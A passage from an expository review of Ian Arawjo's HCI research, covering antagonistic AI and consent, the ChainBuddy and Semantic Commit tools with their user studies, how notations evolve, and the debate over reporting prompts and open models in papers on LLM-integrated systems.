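The proposal depends on consent, which is the weakest of these protections. People can't fully agree to a remark they haven't heard, and they can press a stop button only after the remark has hurt them. Cai and colleagues admit that users may be harmed even if they are briefed and free to quit. In the EvalGen study, experienced developers could not say in advance exactly which names a model should pick out of a tweet, so a teenager is unlikely to know in advance which insult will be too much. The Coming-Out Assistant also needs a model that will play a homophobe convincingly, and other people could use that model for abuse.

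A possible benefit might justify some of this risk, but the only evidence for one is the researchers' own experiences and a workshop about hypothetical products. They acknowledge that they did not test whether antagonism works. They also asked GPT-4 to attack a draft of the paper as harshly as it could. Its output included the same criticism about missing evidence, and a jibe that they had waded into ethical trouble "with the glee of a child jumping into a mud puddle". They were somewhat defensive at first, but then revised the paper.

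The episode is a fair example of useful antagonism, since they had asked for it and it was aimed at their draft. It also shows that much of the benefit comes from disagreement alone. A polite reviewer could have told them that the evidence was missing, and a model can correct a user's mistake without being rude.

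## What does Arawjo's group in Montréal study now?

According to his biography on Mila's website, Arawjo's current projects combine programming, AI and HCI. They include studying "how new AI capabilities can help us reimagine the practice of programming", and he continues to work on LLM evaluation. Three of the main papers since his move to Montréal are about expressing what a person wants in a form that a computer can use. A fourth is about how researchers should describe software that relies on an LLM.

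### A first draft from ChainBuddy

ChainForge saves people much of the programming, but they still have to decide what to test and how. The museum curator from the earlier example would begin with an empty screen. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2024) addresses this "blank page problem" with an assistant inside ChainForge that draws the first version of the diagram.

The curator types an aim, such as comparing three ways of asking for a label. ChainBuddy replies with a form of up to three questions, and the curator answers whichever seem useful. An earlier version kept asking questions one at a time, which pilot users found slow and stressful. When the curator presses a button, a planner LLM divides the request into tasks, most of which correspond to a single node. Other LLMs then write the nodes and connect them. After 10 to 20 seconds, the curator has an editable diagram with sample inputs,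 prompts, models and usually an evaluator.

Arawjo wrote 27 test requests that ChainBuddy should have been able to handle. Six AI specialists graded the resulting pipelines from 1 to 5, with two graders for each. The average was 4.09, where a 4 meant one or two easily fixed problems. The graders complained most often about the evaluators, which drew criticism in 14 pipelines. Some evaluators gave an LLM vague criteria, and others used code that was too strict about the format of an answer. ChainForge's users had also found the evaluation step hard.

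In the user study, 12 people, mostly from computer science and engineering, each set up two workflows for finding the best prompt, one with ChainBuddy and one without. One task was about making emails more professional, and the other was about turning long paragraphs into tweets. The specialists graded the workflows without knowing which ones ChainBuddy had helped make.

They gave clearly higher grades to the workflows made with the assistant. About two thirds of the workflows made without it did not compare two prompts at all, although that was the point of the exercise and a tutorial had just shown participants how to do it. Participants were rightly more confident with the assistant and found the work less mentally demanding, but they rated their own success about the same either way. They apparently didn't notice how much worse their unaided work was. Zhang and Arawjo compare this to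 the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the means to judge their own performance.

The grades measure ChainBuddy's drafts more than what people learned from them. Seven participants barely edited the draft during the set task, so the specialists were largely grading ChainBuddy's output. One draft failed to compare two prompts, and the participant did not fix it.

Some bad drafts would be harder to spot. When someone asks for a test of gender bias, ChainBuddy usually drafts one that checks whether a model solves a maths problem less often when the prompt mentions a particular gender. A model could pass that test and still give men and women different career advice, and a user who can't judge the draft might not test any further.

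The study's main limit is its narrow scope, since both tasks involved comparing prompts and 12 participants are too few to show who benefits most. Zhang and Arawjo also found no reliable time savings.

Arawjo also worked with Jinghui Cheng and others on StarCharM, a game modding project that uses generative AI to help players of the farming game *Stardew Valley* add their own characters. The ten players who tried it were excited to see their ideas come to life but struggled to get content rich enough for complex characters, and some worried about originality.

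### When instructions conflict

ChainBuddy deals with the start of a project. On longer projects, people change their minds, and an AI system may still be following what they said months ago. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) study what they call intent specifications, which are written records of what a user wants. An AI system consults these records, and they have to stay consistent as they change. Examples include the rules that programmers write for coding agents, the memories that ChatGPT keeps about a user, and the design document for a game.

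Suppose the museum's list contains the instruction "Use no more than fifty words per label", and the curator now adds "Write everything in English and French". A text search would not connect the two because they share no important words. They conflict if the fifty words must cover both languages, but not if each language gets fifty, and only the curator can decide which limit applies.

Semantic Commit checks for such conflicts in two steps. It first retrieves the entries most relevant to the new instruction, using a graph it has already built to link the things and ideas mentioned in the list. GPT-4o then sorts these entries into direct conflicts, ambiguous cases and those that can stay as they are. Direct conflicts appear in red and ambiguous ones in pink, with an explanation. The word limit would probably turn pink, and the curator could change it to "fifty words per language", ask the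 AI for a rewrite, or dismiss the warning.

People who tried early versions considered a missed conflict catastrophic and a false alarm a small nuisance, so the team made the system err toward flagging too much. They used ChainForge to test its prompts. On four small collections with 78 prepared changes, the system's recall, the share of real conflicts it found, was 1.6 times that of a simpler method that gives an LLM the whole list at once. But a smaller share of its warnings were correct, and the two methods tied on a measure that combines recall with the share of correct warnings.

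Twelve people then used both Semantic Commit and Canvas, the document editor in ChatGPT, to add new information to lists of 30 entries. One list described a game set on Mars, and the other held an AI financial adviser's memory of a student.

| | Semantic Commit | ChatGPT Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| Edits per task, by person or AI | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the person triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |
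| People who ran out of time on one part | 5 | 4 |

Most participants wanted a say in individual changes, and nine said Semantic Commit gave them more control. Six always checked for conflicts before anything changed, while five let the AI propose changes immediately and then reviewed them. But one participant called the confirmation steps "overkill" when there were few conflicts.

In software engineering, impact analysis means working out what a change will affect before making it. Vaithilingam and colleagues argue that AI agents should offer it, since many coding tools edit files first and leave the user to review the changes afterwards. Half of a small group chose it freely, which is reasonable evidence that it should be available, but not that it should be compulsory.

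The team had expected the extra reviewing to feel like more work, but participants reported no significant difference in workload. The researchers suggest the greater control made up for the effort. That may be right, but with 12 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

Participants also trusted both tools more than they said they did. Canvas failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without checking further. With Semantic Commit, five people skipped entries that had no highlight. Highlighting therefore makes people less likely to check entries where the system has missed a conflict.

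The team measured edits, time and opinions, but not whether an AI agent behaved better with the revised list, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. More edits could mean more careful work or just more fiddling. Thirty entries is also short for a record that might grow over years.

### How people invent notations

Intent specifications use ordinary language, but people who work together often invent something more compact, such as a set of boxes and arrows on a whiteboard. In "How Notations Evolve", Zhang and colleagues ask how such inventions become established notations. They extend the historical approach of "To Write Code" well beyond programming. They began with music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, then added cases such as juggling notation and Markdown, a simple way to format text. Comparing published histories and some original documents, they identified 33 recurring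 patterns and grouped them into three social stages:

- In invention and incubation, someone adapts a familiar notation to a new problem and tries it on many examples.
- In dispersion and divergence, other people adopt the notation and change it to suit their own needs.
- In institutionalization and sanctification, committees, textbooks and software fix the accepted form, and changing it becomes expensive.

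SignWriting, a notation for sign languages, went through all of them. Its inventor, Sutton, developed it from her dance notation, which placed stick figures on the five lines of sheet music. The lines gradually disappeared. Deaf users began stacking the symbols vertically, like a body, and objected to drawing a head when it added no meaning. In 1984 two Deaf staff members pointed out that the notation showed signs as an observer sees them, not as the signer does. Sutton agreed, but the change took more than four years because ten years of textbooks used the old view.

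Zhang and colleagues also describe three functions that a notation can acquire over time. It is descriptive when people use it to record what they already know. It becomes generative when they use it to think of something new, as when a composer writes a piece without touching an instrument. It becomes evaluative when they judge the world by what the notation can express. For example, sheet music is poor at recording timbre and blue notes, so some musicologists have treated these as less important.

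Based on these patterns, they advise designers that software for defining your own notation should help people list what varies in their subject and decide what is worth showing. It should keep track of which visual features, such as colour and size, already have a meaning. It should also warn about misleading resemblances. If someone invents a battle game with X's and O's on a grid, for example, it might warn that players will expect tic-tac-toe. People should be able to test a notation while they are still changing it, and to keep a personal variant of an established one.

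One example came from the team's own whiteboard. To represent what a human and an AI system both understand, the researchers drew a circle for the human and a square for the AI, overlapping as in a Venn diagram. The overlap wrongly implied that the two could hold identical beliefs. Software that compared this use of the diagram with the original one might have revealed the mistake earlier.

The advice stems from a worry that AI could make new notations rarer. LLMs are good at translating ideas into existing notations, and developers may prefer languages that LLMs handle well. The paper quotes a programmer who works mainly in Python for this reason. The concern is plausible, but one programmer's habits are weak evidence of a general trend.

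The history is more convincing as an account of past notations than as a guide to creating new ones. Most of the cases are notations that caught on, so some of the patterns may be just as common among forgotten ones. Nobody has yet built the proposed software and tested whether it helps.

### What to report about an LLM

ChainBuddy and Semantic Commit are both LLM-integrated systems, meaning software that queries an LLM while it runs. More than a third of the papers at UIST in 2025 reported such a system. In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 authors about writing and reviewing papers like these.

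Interviewees described a loss of trust. Because an LLM's output varies, a reviewer can't tell whether a paper's examples are typical or the best of a hundred attempts. Fourteen interviewees thought such papers now needed a technical evaluation as well as a user study. One had to run a comparison that cost about $20,000 to get a paper accepted.

Reviewers of ChainBuddy also demanded a technical evaluation. ChainBuddy's results give that demand some support, because if people can't tell how good their own workflows are, their approval of a tool is weak evidence that it works.

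Many interviewees had also encountered the term "LLM wrapper", which reviewers use to dismiss a system as trivial. The interviewees' definitions ranged from any system with an LLM in it to a boring chatbot. Felix Navarro and colleagues advise reviewers to state their actual objection instead of using the term. Arawjo himself used it in the title of a 2024 blog post, "LLM Wrapper Papers Are Hurting HCI Research", which influenced UIST's 2025 rules for rejecting papers without a full review.

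The team asked 30 researchers with at least 15 years in HCI to comment on its recommendations, and six did. The paper's own reviewers wanted a gentler tone, so the published version offers "considerations". On a companion website, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, in *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, keep the more direct wording. They give authors eight guidelines:

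1. Explain why an LLM suits the task.
2. Play down "LLM" and "AI" in the title, abstract and introduction if they are not central to the contribution.
3. Consider whether better models will soon make the contribution obsolete.
4. Report the prompts and settings that affect the main claims, and always give the exact model and version.
5. Describe how the team developed and refined the LLM components.
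6. Show how the LLM fits into the whole system without overwhelming the reader.
7. Test the components that are central to the claims on a small set of typical inputs, perhaps 30 to 100.
8. Describe errors and limitations.

A system in which the LLM only powers a "summarise" button needs less of this than one that gives health advice.

### The dispute over prompts and open models

The fourth guideline is narrower than some other researchers want. Pang and colleagues, who reviewed LLM papers at CHI, recommend disclosing all prompts. A software engineering preprint recommends that authors publish even the prompts they tried and abandoned. Full disclosure lets readers check and reuse the work without relying on authors to decide which details matter. One interviewee recalled that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, and the resulting paper didn't mention this.

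Most interviewees favoured reporting only some prompts. An agent system may contain hundreds, and printing them all could make it hard to find the few that explain how the system works. These interviewees would report a prompt if a claim depends on it, if it was hard to write, or if others could use it.

This is a good argument about a paper's main text but a weaker one about supplementary files, which have room for a hundred prompts. Felix Navarro and colleagues themselves suggest that conferences consider requiring authors to submit code or equivalent material, which would usually include the final prompts. The remaining disagreement is mostly about abandoned prompts. Recording every attempt would be tedious, but it would show how much trial and error a good result took.

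The argument about open models, which researchers can download and run themselves, is harder to settle. Pang and colleagues recommend them, and the software engineering preprint recommends including at least one as a baseline. A company can change or withdraw a proprietary model without warning, and then nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Critics of large models also point to their energy use.

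Most interviewees nevertheless preferred proprietary models. Those who tried open ones often found them worse and slower, and a delay can change how people react to an interface. Comparisons with ChatGPT can also be harder to interpret when the system being tested uses a different model. Some interviewees chose open models to protect users' privacy. Many thought that repeating a study exactly mattered less in HCI, as long as another team could recreate the interaction with a different model.

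The interviews help explain these choices but are weaker evidence that the choices are justified. The interviewees stood to benefit from lighter requirements, and people with bad experiences of reviewing may have been more likely to volunteer. Arawjo and his co-authors also build such systems, and they acknowledge that they used OpenAI's models partly because OpenAI gave them research credits. They would use badges or awards to encourage open models rather than require them.

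A requirement could also be narrower than either side proposes. Speed matters most when a person is waiting for a response, so it is a poor reason to leave open models out of a technical evaluation. Semantic Commit's test on 78 prepared changes could run overnight on an open model, and other researchers could still repeat it if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.
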